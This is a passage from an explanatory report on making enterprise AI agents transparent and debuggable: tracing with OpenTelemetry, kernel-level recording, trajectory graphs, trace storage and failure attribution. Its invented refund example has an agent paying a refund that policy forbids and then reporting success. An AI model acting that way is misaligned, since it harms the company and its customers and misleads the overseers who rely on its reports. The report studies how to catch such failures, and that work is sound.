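# Transparency and debuggability of autonomous AI agents in enterprises

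## What does it mean for an AI agent to be transparent, debuggable and trustworthy?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using software tools, to reach a goal. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can search a company's files, change a database record, send a message or move money. It may take dozens of such steps before a person looks at the result. Early interest centred on agents that write code, but Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, expect any organization with a sizeable workflow to find parts of it worth automating. In their example, a bank hands loan approval to an agent, which could cause security, compliance or functional problems in the bank's other processes.

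Transparency is the degree to which a given person can learn what an agent did, why, and on whose authority. Debuggability is the degree to which an engineer can locate a failure, reproduce it, repair it and show that the repair holds. Transparency, debuggability and trustworthiness are separate properties, and an agent can have a lot of one and very little of the others.

### The agent loop

Much of an agent is ordinary software. The model takes in text and produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

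1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, and the user's request. Codex adds a description of its permissions and the folder it is working in.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run some function.
3. If the model requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
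4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex keeps each request to the model stateless, so the harness resends the history every time, and the prompt at each step contains all the information the model has about the task so far. A company can store these prompts and use them to investigate a failure.

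A company can hold a full copy of what passed through the agent's loop and still be unable to read parts of it. In Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary plus an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can handle in one call), Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that also includes an encrypted item.

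The message that ends the agent's loop also deserves some suspicion, because the model writes it and nothing in the loop checks it against the work. In Bolin's example, the agent tells the user that it has added the file they asked for.

An agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps it takes in one run. Huo and colleagues divide each step into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took, and what came back from the environment. A trace is the stored record of a trajectory. Engineers arrange it as a tree of spans, where each span is a timed entry for one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. They borrowed these terms from web software. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, gives the example of a web page that loads through a gateway, a service and a database, with one span for each.

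### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests, and one run takes 12 steps. At step 4 the agent searches the company's documents and retrieves last year's refund policy. At step 9 it pays the customer a $480 refund that the current policy forbids, and at step 12 it reports success.

Every tool in this run worked. The search returned a genuine company document and the payment system made a valid payment, so a dashboard that counts software errors would show none.

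### Six terms, and where they come apart

| Term | Meaning | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far a given person can learn what the agent did, why, and on whose authority | A manager can find out that the agent paid $480, under which policy, and who allowed it to make payments |
| Observability | How well engineers can work out a system's internal state from the data it emits while running | The trace contains the document from step 4, and not merely a note that a search took place |
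| Interpretability | Methods for understanding the computation inside the model | A researcher can test which parts of the prompt drove the model towards paying |
| Explainability | The capacity to give people a reason in terms they can use | A support employee can tell the customer why the money arrived |
| Auditability | How far an outsider can verify the record and trace it to its origin | An auditor can confirm that nobody altered the trace afterwards |
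| Debuggability | How far an engineer can locate, reproduce and repair a failure, and show that the repair holds | An engineer finds step 4, makes the error happen again, fixes it, and shows that it stays fixed |

Definitions of these terms vary. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, defines transparency as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about a system. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, defines it by how much information is available to the people who interact with the system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft standard with a stricter definition, under which the information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. If the retailer sent its customer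 the raw trace of all 12 steps, it would arguably meet NIST's basic definition, although NIST adds that meaningful transparency suits the reader's role. It would not meet the IEEE definition, because few customers could understand the trace.

Interpretability and explainability are easily confused because two common usages nearly reverse their meanings. For NIST, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why, meaning the sense of an output for its user. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) follows a research usage in which interpretability is insight into the model's internal mechanisms, mostly for developers and researchers, and explainability is a justification given to users after the fact. The meanings are therefore likely to switch between a compliance document and a research paper. The research usage is more useful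 for agents because it separates examining a model's internals from explaining a decision to a customer, which are different jobs done by different people.

The differences between the terms matter most when something has gone wrong. For instance, a complete log can leave the reason for an action unknown. Suppose the retailer's trace holds every prompt, tool call and result, with the old policy at step 4 and the payment at step 9. This order does not prove that the policy caused the payment. The model may have paid because the customer's message was angry, or it might have paid under the current policy too.

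The IEEE draft's scale for accident investigators reflects this gap. In the version for robots, level 2 requires a time-stamped record of sensor inputs, user commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues point out that level 4 needs access to internal processes that a robot's programming interface would not normally expose. A language model's written reasoning resembles a level 4 record, but *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fluent rationale does not necessarily reflect the computation that generated the output.

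An explanation can also be good without helping an engineer fix the problem. The agent could tell the customer that it paid because the refund policy allowed the payment. That is a fair account of the run, given the policy the agent had retrieved, but it doesn't help an engineer work out why the search returned last year's document. The cause could be the search query, the ranking of results, or someone leaving the old policy in the document store. A check on payments at step 9 might be a better fix than correcting any of these.

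The engineer can also debug the agent satisfactorily without interpretability. For example, they might delete the old policy and see the failure stop, but never learn how the text it read affected the model's output.

The agent must also be auditable. A trace that the engineering team can edit is fine for finding a bug but is poor evidence in a dispute, so Raza and colleagues want the record to be cryptographically signed and timestamped. An agent can have all of these properties and still be wrong. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

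### Who needs to see what

The definition of transparency refers to "a given person" because people need different things from the same run. The IEEE draft lists five audiences: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Raza and colleagues list end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. In a company that runs agents, four kinds of people matter most.

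The engineer needs the exact prompts, the full text of tool results, the timing and the version of everything. They have time to read all this because the run is over.

The operator on duty watches agents at work and has to decide quickly whether to stop one. Raza and colleagues put developers and operators in a single class, which hides this time pressure. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for problems such as unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps. They also recommend deciding in advance which actions need human review before they happen. In the refund run, an alert is worth $480 if it arrives before step 9 and much less if it arrives after. Since no step failed in the technical sense, requiring approval for large payments seems more likely to help here than an alert on errors.

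The customer or employee affected by the decision needs a reason in plain language and a way to object. Raza and colleagues observe that a technically complete trace may be useless to a user seeking recourse. In the refund case, the people affected include the customer who got the money and might have to return it, and any customer whose identical request the company refused the same week.

An auditor needs a record that links an outcome to the decision behind it and that an outsider can verify without relying on the engineer's word.

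Raza and colleagues propose that one execution trace can supply all these views, with summaries for users and signed records for auditors. This seems right for questions about what happened during the run, but less convincing for questions about who authorized the agent's actions. Before the run started, the retailer had decided to let an agent pay out hundreds of dollars without approval, and a trace of the 12 steps may not show who made that decision. NIST gives transparency a wider scope, which includes design and deployment decisions and who made them.

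The IEEE draft treats the audiences as independent. Each has its own scale, running from 0 to 5, and a high score for one implies nothing about another. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and ask for the level reached for each group. (IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* covers the published version, IEEE 7001-2021, which keeps the separate levels.)

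A fictional maker of cleaning robots for hospitals illustrates how a company might choose its levels. For accident investigators, it chooses level 3, a log of high-level decisions. It leaves out the reasons for those decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The same argument supports including reasons in a refund agent's log. The agent can read any document the search returns and compose its own tool calls, so its range of behaviour is wide and a log without reasons leaves far more unexplained.

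More disclosure is not always better. Winfield and colleagues list security and privacy among the principles that can conflict with transparency. For example, a full trace of a refund request also records what the customer told the company.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See), a review of decades of research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

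NIST lists seven groups of characteristics for trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy, fairness, and accountability together with transparency. It treats one group, "valid and reliable", as a necessary condition for the others. NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, which says a reliable item does what it is supposed to do, without failure, for a stated length of time in stated circumstances. By this definition, the refund agent might well be reliable for simple returns but unreliable in the month after a policy changes.

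Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust in a system matches its capabilities. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. People can also trust some of a system's functions more than others, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A support manager might trust the refund agent to read order numbers but still check which policy it had used.

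Trust in an agent should match its reliability, so raising trust is not an achievement in itself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research asks people how far they trust a system overall, whereas calibration is a relation between that trust and what the system can do. A company whose staff survey finds high trust in an agent therefore still doesn't know whether that trust is justified. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from the automation literature, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A manager's trust in the refund agent fails this condition if it comes from the agent's confident closing messages, even in a month when every refund is correct.

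Reliance is easier to measure than trust. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers who use AI, reduces reliance to how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are necessary. For example, if 90 of 100 proposed refunds are correct and a supervisor approves all 100 without reading them, the supervisor accepts every correct refund but catches none of the ten errors. Someone who measured only the share of correct outcomes would record 90 percent and miss this failure.

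The amount of checking needed depends on the person and the stakes. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) argues that trust in coding agents varies with the user, the conditions of use and the consequences of failure. It cites a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users of AI tools accepted few of the tools' initial suggestions. A developer can discard a bad suggestion with almost no effort, whereas a payment is harder to reverse.

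Transparency should help with all this, but it can also hinder it. NIST writes that transparency increases confidence in an AI system by promoting understanding. It should do so only when the system deserves that confidence. Someone who opens the refund trace and notices last year's date on the policy should become less confident. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. A better test of a transparency feature than confidence is whether people who have it catch more errors without rejecting more good work.

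### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

When a conventional program fails, it often throws an exception, an error that identifies the line of code where execution failed, and the engineer starts there. Huo and colleagues list several reasons why agents do not offer such a starting point.

First, an agent can fail silently, producing a wrong or unsafe result while every component runs normally, as the refund agent does. In the harness, a payment that the policy forbids and one that it allows are the same function call with different numbers.

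Runs also vary because a model's output is partly random, so the same request can lead to different tool calls and results. If a test fails once and then passes, the cause may be a real defect, an unlucky sample, a change in the environment, or some mixture. If the refund agent retrieves the old policy in one run out of five, an engineer who changes something irrelevant and tries again will still see a correct run four times out of five.

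Huo and colleagues overstate the contrast with traditional software when they describe it as deterministic. OpenTelemetry recommends tracing for ordinary distributed systems because they commonly have nondeterministic problems that are hard to reproduce on a developer's own machine. Agents differ because the part that varies also makes the decisions. An engineer could open the code of a conventional refund system and read the rule that approved a payment, but the agent has no such line of code.

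Correctness is also harder to define. A conventional test compares the output with an expected value, but many replies to the refund request would be acceptable, including a polite refusal, however it is worded, and a transfer to a human colleague. A test has to accept all of these and still fail any run that makes the payment. Huo and colleagues borrow from software testing the idea of checking properties that should hold in every run. Such a property is easy to state for refunds, where no refund should exceed what the current policy allows, but would be much harder to state for an agent that writes market research. There is also no accepted measure of when testing is sufficient. A test suite can execute every line of the harness and still sample only a small fraction of what the model might do.

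Finally, a mistake and its visible effect can be far apart. Huo and colleagues describe a trajectory of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. In a shorter example from Zhu and colleagues, an error in what the agent perceives limits its reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that, and causes a failure at the seventh step. Both examples are illustrations, not measurements, but the mechanism follows from the agent's loop, in which each result goes into the prompt for every later step. The mistake is also harder to find in a long task, because the record can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and most of it is unrelated to the failure. The mistake may even come from an earlier task, since some agents keep a memory from one task to the next. Zhu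 and colleagues find that interpretability tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored, or how outdated ones shape its reasoning.

In the refund run, only five steps separate the error from the bad payment, but that is enough to mislead an engineer. Starting from the payment at step 9, the engineer finds that the model applied the policy in its prompt. The error to correct is at step 4, which researchers call the decisive error step: the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition depends on a run that never took place, in which the agent retrieves the current policy and then declines to pay. The engineer can read all 12 steps of the trace and still not know whether correcting step 4 would have prevented the payment.

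## What has to be recorded so that a run can be inspected?

An engineer can find last year's policy at step 4 of the refund run only if the harness stored the text the search returned. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording agents, the harness leaves this text out unless someone changes a setting. Without that change, the trace shows that the agent ran a search, how long the search took and that it finished without an error, but not what it returned.

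### How a harness builds a trace

The harness records the run while it works through the loop of model calls and tool calls:

1. When the customer's request arrives, the harness opens a span for the whole run. This span has a name, a start time, an identifier of its own and a trace identifier, which every later span in the run will share.
2. Before it calls the model, the harness opens a child span that carries its parent's identifier. When the reply arrives, the harness adds the token counts and closes the span.
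3. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness opens another child span, runs the function, notes any error and closes the span.
4. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, that agent's run becomes a child span with its own model calls and tool calls beneath it.
5. When the model produces its final message, the harness closes the span it opened at the start.

A viewing tool can draw the tree from the parent identifiers, even if the spans arrive out of order.

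The retailer's payment service is a separate program, so its work has to be linked to the right trace. Engineers do this with context propagation. The harness adds a `traceparent` header to its request, containing the identifiers of the trace and the current span. The payment service gives its own span the same trace identifier and records the harness's span as the parent. If an older service does not read the header, the tree stops at the tool call.

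Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for tracing agents that reach their tools through a gateway, shows why the gateway's activity has to be recorded as well as the agent's. In one of its examples, an agent asks to delete a customer's data and the gateway refuses. The agent's own span for the tool call has the status "OK", and the refusal appears only in the gateway's spans. The proposal also calls for passing along identifiers for the agent and for the user who delegated authority to it, which later help establish who allowed what.

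Here is the refund run as a span tree. In this example, the agent asks a second agent for a fraud check at step 8, and the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. All the figures are invented, and the routine steps share a line to save space.

```
SPAN                                           TIME    TOKENS IN / OUT    COST
invoke_agent refund-agent                     28.8 s   86,600 / 1,700   28.53¢
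├─ steps 1–3: 3 model calls, 3 tool calls      6.0 s   10,400 /   260    3.51¢
├─ step 4: chat                                1.5 s    5,000 /   100    1.65¢
├─ step 4: execute_tool search_documents       0.4 s        –               –
├─ steps 5–7: 3 model calls, 3 tool calls      6.3 s   22,400 /   300    7.17¢
├─ step 8: chat                                1.6 s    8,400 /   100    2.67¢
├─ step 8: invoke_agent fraud-check            2.5 s    4,000 /   200    1.50¢
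│  └─ chat                                     2.5 s    4,000 /   200    1.50¢
├─ step 9: chat                                2.2 s    8,600 /   200    2.88¢
├─ step 9: execute_tool issue_refund           0.8 s        –               –
│  └─ payment service: POST /refunds           0.6 s        –               –
├─ steps 10–11: 2 model calls, 2 tool calls    5.6 s   18,200 /   400    6.06¢
└─ step 12: chat                               1.9 s    9,600 /   140    3.09¢
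```

Every span in this tree has the status "OK", and none of the times or costs point to step 4. The tree is more useful for understanding the bill. Because the history is re-sent, the agents read 86,600 tokens in total, although the longest single prompt has 9,600.

OpenTelemetry defines attributes for token counts but none for money, so a viewing tool has to calculate the cost column from the counts and a price list. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts from different sources don't mean the same thing, and advises converting them to one definition before they reach a cost dashboard. For example, OpenTelemetry's input count should include tokens that the provider has cached, so a dashboard that adds them again will overstate the cost. Adding up every span in the tree also overstates the cost, because a parent span's total already includes its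 children's.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names for spans and their attributes, the labelled facts attached to each span. According to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, the project wrote them because tools for viewing and grading agents come from many vendors, and a company whose traces follow one vendor's format is locked in to that format.

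Model, tool and agent spans cover most of an agent's run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the model and tool spans, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the agent span.

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes, where available | Recorded only if someone opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; token totals | Instructions and messages |
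| `chat` | One model call | Provider; model requested and model that answered; temperature; token counts; reason the output ended | Instructions, input messages, output messages, list of available tools |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool name, type and description; call identifier; type of error | Arguments and result |

The trace records both the model requested and the model that responded. These can differ when a harness requests a model by a general name and a particular dated version responds, and knowing the difference is useful in debugging.

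The right-hand column holds most of what an engineer would want to read. OpenTelemetry doesn't record it by default because prompts and outputs are often large and likely to contain personal data, and because a company may want to give fewer people access to them than to timings and error counts. Companies using OpenTelemetry can leave content unrecorded, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends storing content elsewhere for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, and recording it on the spans mainly for settings such as pre-production testing.

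The agent, model and tool spans all have the status "Development", as do the attributes specific to generative AI, so their definitions can still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice redirects readers from the project's main documentation to a separate repository for generative AI, which OpenTelemetry had opened by May 2026. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing model calls, the definitions moved in version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, and the schema in the new repository was still unreleased when TrueFoundry wrote.

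OpenTelemetry has also renamed some attributes. In its *Gen AI* attribute list, `gen_ai.system` has become `gen_ai.provider.name`, and "prompt tokens" and "completion tokens" have become "input tokens" and "output tokens". The examples in the Kubernetes proposal still use `gen_ai.system`. OpenTelemetry also says existing tools should keep emitting their old names unless the user asks for the new ones. So two teams in one company can both follow the conventions but use different names, and a query written for one team's traces can miss the other's.

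Arize's tracing tool, Phoenix, uses an earlier set of conventions called OpenInference. Another set, OpenLLMetry, extends OpenTelemetry, and Kubernetes associates it with the companies Traceloop and Langfuse. A company can translate either set's names into OpenTelemetry's while processing the data. Phoenix, Langfuse and LangSmith are common tools for storing and reading agent traces.

Someone also has to write the code that emits the spans. Some agent frameworks include it, which saves users work but can leave them with old conventions until the framework's next update. Others rely on separate libraries, which users can mix but which may be out of date or incompatible. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) notes that covering each new framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a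 team of agents can write this code, with engineers reviewing the plan and the result. Model providers have also begun to supply traces. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta in which its platform exports OpenTelemetry traces.

### What a default trace leaves out

Opting in to recording prompts, arguments and results lets the engineer in the refund case read the old policy in the result of step 4. The record may still lack several other things that shaped the run.

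The record of a run has to show which version of a document the agent retrieved. OpenTelemetry has a separate span for document retrieval, but it specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The identifier is enough while that version is still in the document store. If someone has since deleted or overwritten it, an engineer who looks up the identifier will find nothing, or will find text the agent never saw. Storing the text avoids this, as does storing a version number and keeping a permanent archive of old versions.

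Prompts have the same weakness, because the attribute list includes a prompt's name but not its version. A company can put its own version number in the agent's version attribute, but someone has to update it whenever a prompt changes. Kubernetes suggests referring to prompts by hash, a short code computed from the text. A changed hash shows that the prompt changed, but nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the company still needs to keep a copy.

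Tool descriptions matter because the model reads them when it chooses a tool. The tool span includes the description of the tool the agent called, but the descriptions of the other tools are in the full list, which is opt-in. If the refund agent ran a general search because its `get_current_policy` tool had a badly worded description, a default trace would not show that the better tool existed.

The attribute list doesn't cover an agent's memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around models, recommends logging every memory read and write along with model calls, tool calls and decision branches. Reads and writes made through a tool appear as tool calls. But if the harness inserts memories into the prompt directly, they appear only in the recorded prompt, mixed with the other text and with no indication of when the agent wrote them.

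The lack of a record of changes in outside systems is a larger gap. Step 9 returns a message from the payment service that the refund went through. The message doesn't include the customer's balance before and after, and it wouldn't show that a colleague had refunded the same order by hand a minute earlier. The engineer needs the payment system's own records to see these things, and a shared trace identifier makes the right entry much easier to find.

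The last item to record is the model's reasoning. The attribute list has a count of reasoning tokens but no separate attribute for the reasoning text, which would have to go in the output messages. Some providers withhold or encrypt this text, in which case no setting in the harness can recover it.

### Recording from outside the harness

All of this depends on the harness reporting its own activity. If a coding agent asks the harness to run a script, the trace contains one tool call with the status "OK" and no separate record of the programs the script started or the files it changed.

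*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's activity from the operating system using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the system's kernel. One set of probes reads the agent's traffic with the model just before encryption or just after decryption. Another set records when the agent, or any program it started, launches a program, opens a file or connects to a network. AgentSight then links the model's replies to these events by checking which program started which, whether an event follows a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply appears in the event.

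The method requires no change to the agent and slowed it by an average of 2.9 percent across three programming tasks, each run three times. In one trial, six coding agents worked on the same project, and the record showed them delaying each other through locked files. Zheng and colleagues argue that tracing inside each application would not reveal such delays.

*AgentSight* also states that these signals establish cause "definitively", which seems too strong for a method based partly on timing and matching text. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a case where the method fails. Suppose an agent schedules a job and exits, and the system runs the job an hour later. AgentSight can't connect the job to the agent, because the agent didn't start that program directly and an hour is far outside the time window. LangSmith, Langfuse and OpenTelemetry traces would contain the scheduling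 step but not the job.

When an agent sends the model a new request, AgentLoupe's kernel program creates a label for that request. Any file the agent then writes receives the label, and any program that later opens the file inherits it. In two case studies, Bao and colleagues used these labels to trace a delayed or separate action back to the model interaction behind it. The slowdown was 4.5 to 8.0 percent, and passing labels along caused almost all of the overhead beyond basic recording.

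However, a label records contact and does not prove influence. A program may open a labelled file and ignore its contents, or it can open hundreds of files and collect labels from many requests. AgentLoupe has rules to limit these problems, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often it creates false links or misses real ones.

Recording at this level captures decrypted prompts whether or not anyone opted in to storing them, so it needs at least as much protection as a full trace. It also works only on machines the company controls, so it can't cover an agent that runs on its vendor's servers. Reasoning that the provider has encrypted, as in Codex, stays unreadable. This kind of recording would add little for a refund agent that uses a handful of well-instrumented tools, but it is more valuable for agents that can run arbitrary commands.

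### Turning a log into a graph

A complete record can still be too long to read. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 3,973 runs of coding agents and found that the raw logs averaged 35,664 lines, or about 3 million characters. For one combination of agent and model, the average was over 10 million characters.

Their remedy is a structure called Graphectory, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, define as a directed graph. Each node is a distinct action, identified by its type and its arguments. If the agent repeats an action exactly, the graph returns to the same node, so repetition appears as a loop. The graph has two types of edge:

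- A temporal edge links each action to the one that followed it.
- A structural edge links an action on a larger unit to an action on something inside it, such as a folder and one of its files.

When the two types of edge point in opposite directions, the agent was moving back out of a folder that it had already searched.

The method also labels each action with a phase of the work. For coding agents, the phases are finding the fault (L), patching it (P) and validating the patch (V). A run can then be written as a short string. In one example, two agents fixed the same bug with almost the same patch. The first run is L₅P₅LPV, meaning five actions to find the fault, five edits, another action to find the fault, another edit and a test. The second is L₆P, which has no V because the agent submitted its patch without testing it. Anyone who checked only the final result would have rated the two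 runs equally.

On average, the graphs of the 3,973 runs had about 35 nodes and 50 temporal and structural edges. Jyu and colleagues asked five people to search sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with a command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with the graph viewer. However, everyone used the command-line viewer first, and the tasks favoured a visual display, as Jyu and colleagues point out. The participants were also looking for visible patterns, not the cause of a failure.

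Liu and colleagues also built the graph during runs and warned the agent when it appeared to be stuck or was about to skip a phase. The warnings raised the solve rate by an average of 11.9 percent in 86 cases where the agent had repeatedly gone wrong.

A graph stays small by leaving out information. Liu and colleagues omit the model's reasoning because generic reasoning nodes would add clutter, though the viewer still shows the reasoning when someone clicks on an action. The phase labels also depend on rules written for programming, so a retailer would have to write its own. More seriously, the graph of the faulty refund run has the same shape as the graph of a correct one, because in both the agent searches for a policy, reads it and pays. The runs differ in the text that the search returned. Graphs should therefore help most when an agent wanders or repeats itself, and least when it makes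 a mistake without taking extra steps.

### The cost of keeping everything

Huo and colleagues describe storing and retrieving trajectories in enough detail for debugging as a research problem. The difficulty depends on the agent. If the harness stores the full prompt on every model span, the main refund agent's trace contains 82,600 tokens of prompts, most of which are duplicates. Storing each message once cuts this to roughly 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes, so 100,000 refund runs would need around 4 gigabytes. The same number of coding runs, at the average length Jyu and colleagues found, would need about 300 gigabytes.

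The usual way to reduce volume is sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. The simplest version decides whether to keep a trace at the start of the run, before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the retailer keeps 1 percent of its traces, and 100 out of 100,000 runs pay a forbidden refund. On average it keeps one of the faulty traces, and there is a 37 percent chance that it keeps none (0.99 to the power of 100). The sampler can't easily favour the important runs either. OpenTelemetry specifies that the operation, provider, model and server address should be available to the sampler when an agent span opens, but none of these indicates that the run is about to move money.

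Another option is to wait until the run ends and keep only traces that contain errors or took unusually long. This is much better for capturing crashes, but it would discard the refund run, which had no errors and took 29 seconds. A rule based on consequences, such as keeping every run that pays out more than $100, would have kept it. However, the system must hold all the spans until it can decide, which is awkward for agents that work for hours, and the rule covers only the consequences somebody anticipated.

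Personal and secret data are the harder problem for the refund agent, because customers write about illnesses and bereavements, and tool results can contain addresses or passwords. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes redacting sensitive content in the Collector, a program that receives traces and forwards them to storage. One configuration can then cover many agents, but the text leaves the harness unredacted. Redacting inside the harness avoids this, but every team has to set it up correctly.

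A record can also describe sensitive data without repeating it. In another of the Kubernetes examples, a gateway blocks an email containing a social security number and a credit card number. The gateway's span lists the two types of data and the field where it found them, but not the numbers. An engineer can see from this why the gateway blocked the email, but can't check whether it mistook an order number for a card number.

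The main ways of limiting what a trace contains all remove something that an engineer might need:

| Remedy | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Record no content | The text needed to find most silent failures |
| Store content separately, with a reference on the span | The link between the two, if one store deletes its copy first. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write the reference |
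| Store each message once | The exact prompt, if the harness shortened or rewrote the history during the run |
| Cut long messages short | Whatever came after the cut, such as a date at the foot of a policy |
| Delete anything that looks like personal data | Values that the engineer needs to follow, while personal details in unexpected wording remain |
| Replace each value with a consistent code | The ability to see that a value was malformed. If the code is a plain hash, someone can also work out short values, such as phone numbers, by trying them all |

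Separate storage looks like the best choice for the refund agent. The volume is small enough to keep every run, and the retailer can let the whole engineering team see the spans while restricting customers' messages to a few people. OpenTelemetry also recommends that if a harness has a function for uploading content, the function should run even when the sampler drops the span. The text of a rare failure can therefore be kept even when its trace is not, although an engineer would have to find it without the span that pointed to it.

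## Can the step where a run went wrong be found?

Even with every prompt and result on record, finding the faulty step in the refund run is slow because somebody has to read all 12 steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts marked the faulty steps in failed runs. Each expert needed about 14 minutes per run for runs averaging 8 steps and 31 minutes for runs averaging 33. At 14 minutes each, 100 faulty refund runs would take one person about 23 hours. Most research on the problem therefore uses an LLM judge, a language model that reads another agent's trace and identifies the step that caused the failure.

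### What goes wrong

Several groups have catalogued agents' mistakes. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy for systems in which several agents work together, lists 14 failure modes. Its sample contains more than 1,600 traces, according to Huo and colleagues. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the modes as failures of design, coordination and verification. MAST's labels apply to a whole run, so a company can use them to learn that its agents often skip verification, but not where in a given run they skipped it.

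TRAIL, also from 2025, marks where each error occurs in a trace. According to *CatchBench* (2026), TRAIL's human annotators found 841 errors in 148 traces of agents answering research questions and fixing software, an average of about 5.7 per trace. Most of the work in diagnosis is deciding which of these errors mattered.

Bouzenia and Pradel studied 120 trajectories of coding agents and identified recurring antipatterns, meaning habits that tend to lead to trouble. A later study of coding agents is about ten times larger and adds timing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses, and marked three moments in each:

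- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure
- the point after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign that something was wrong

Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and showed a visible sign by about step 16. Most of the decisive errors were epistemic, meaning they concerned what the agent knew or assumed. The refund agent's belief that last year's policy still applies would be an example. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may fail later or differently.

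### The formal problem

Failure attribution means finding the step, and the agent, that caused a failed run. Take a failed trajectory with steps s₁, s₂, …, s_T. For any step t, imagine replacing s_t with a correct step s′_t, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the agent continue from there. The decisive error step is

t* = min { t : s_t is wrong, and the run continued from s′_t succeeds }

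and the responsible agent is whichever one acted at t*.

Without the word "wrong", the definition would include harmless steps where the agent could have done something unusually clever, such as asking a manager about the refund at step 2. The definition specifies the earliest step because several corrections may each be enough. In the refund run, the agent could have retrieved the current policy at step 4 or declined to pay at step 9, and step 4 meets the definition because it comes first.

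An LLM judge given only the trace has to predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Some methods, such as DoVer, rerun the agent to check, but the reruns may have different outcomes. If the agent retrieved the current policy and then declined to pay in nine runs out of ten, the formula would need a threshold for how many reruns must succeed for step 4 to count as decisive.

### Reading the trace

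Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, appeared in 2025. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and decisive step marked by hand. An algorithm designed the systems behind 126 of the runs, and people designed the ones behind the other 58. The benchmark came with three simple methods:

1. All at once: the judge reads the whole trace and names a step.
2. Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it believes it has seen the decisive error.
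3. Binary search: the judge decides which half of the trace contains the error, then splits that half, and so on. A run of 128 steps takes seven decisions.

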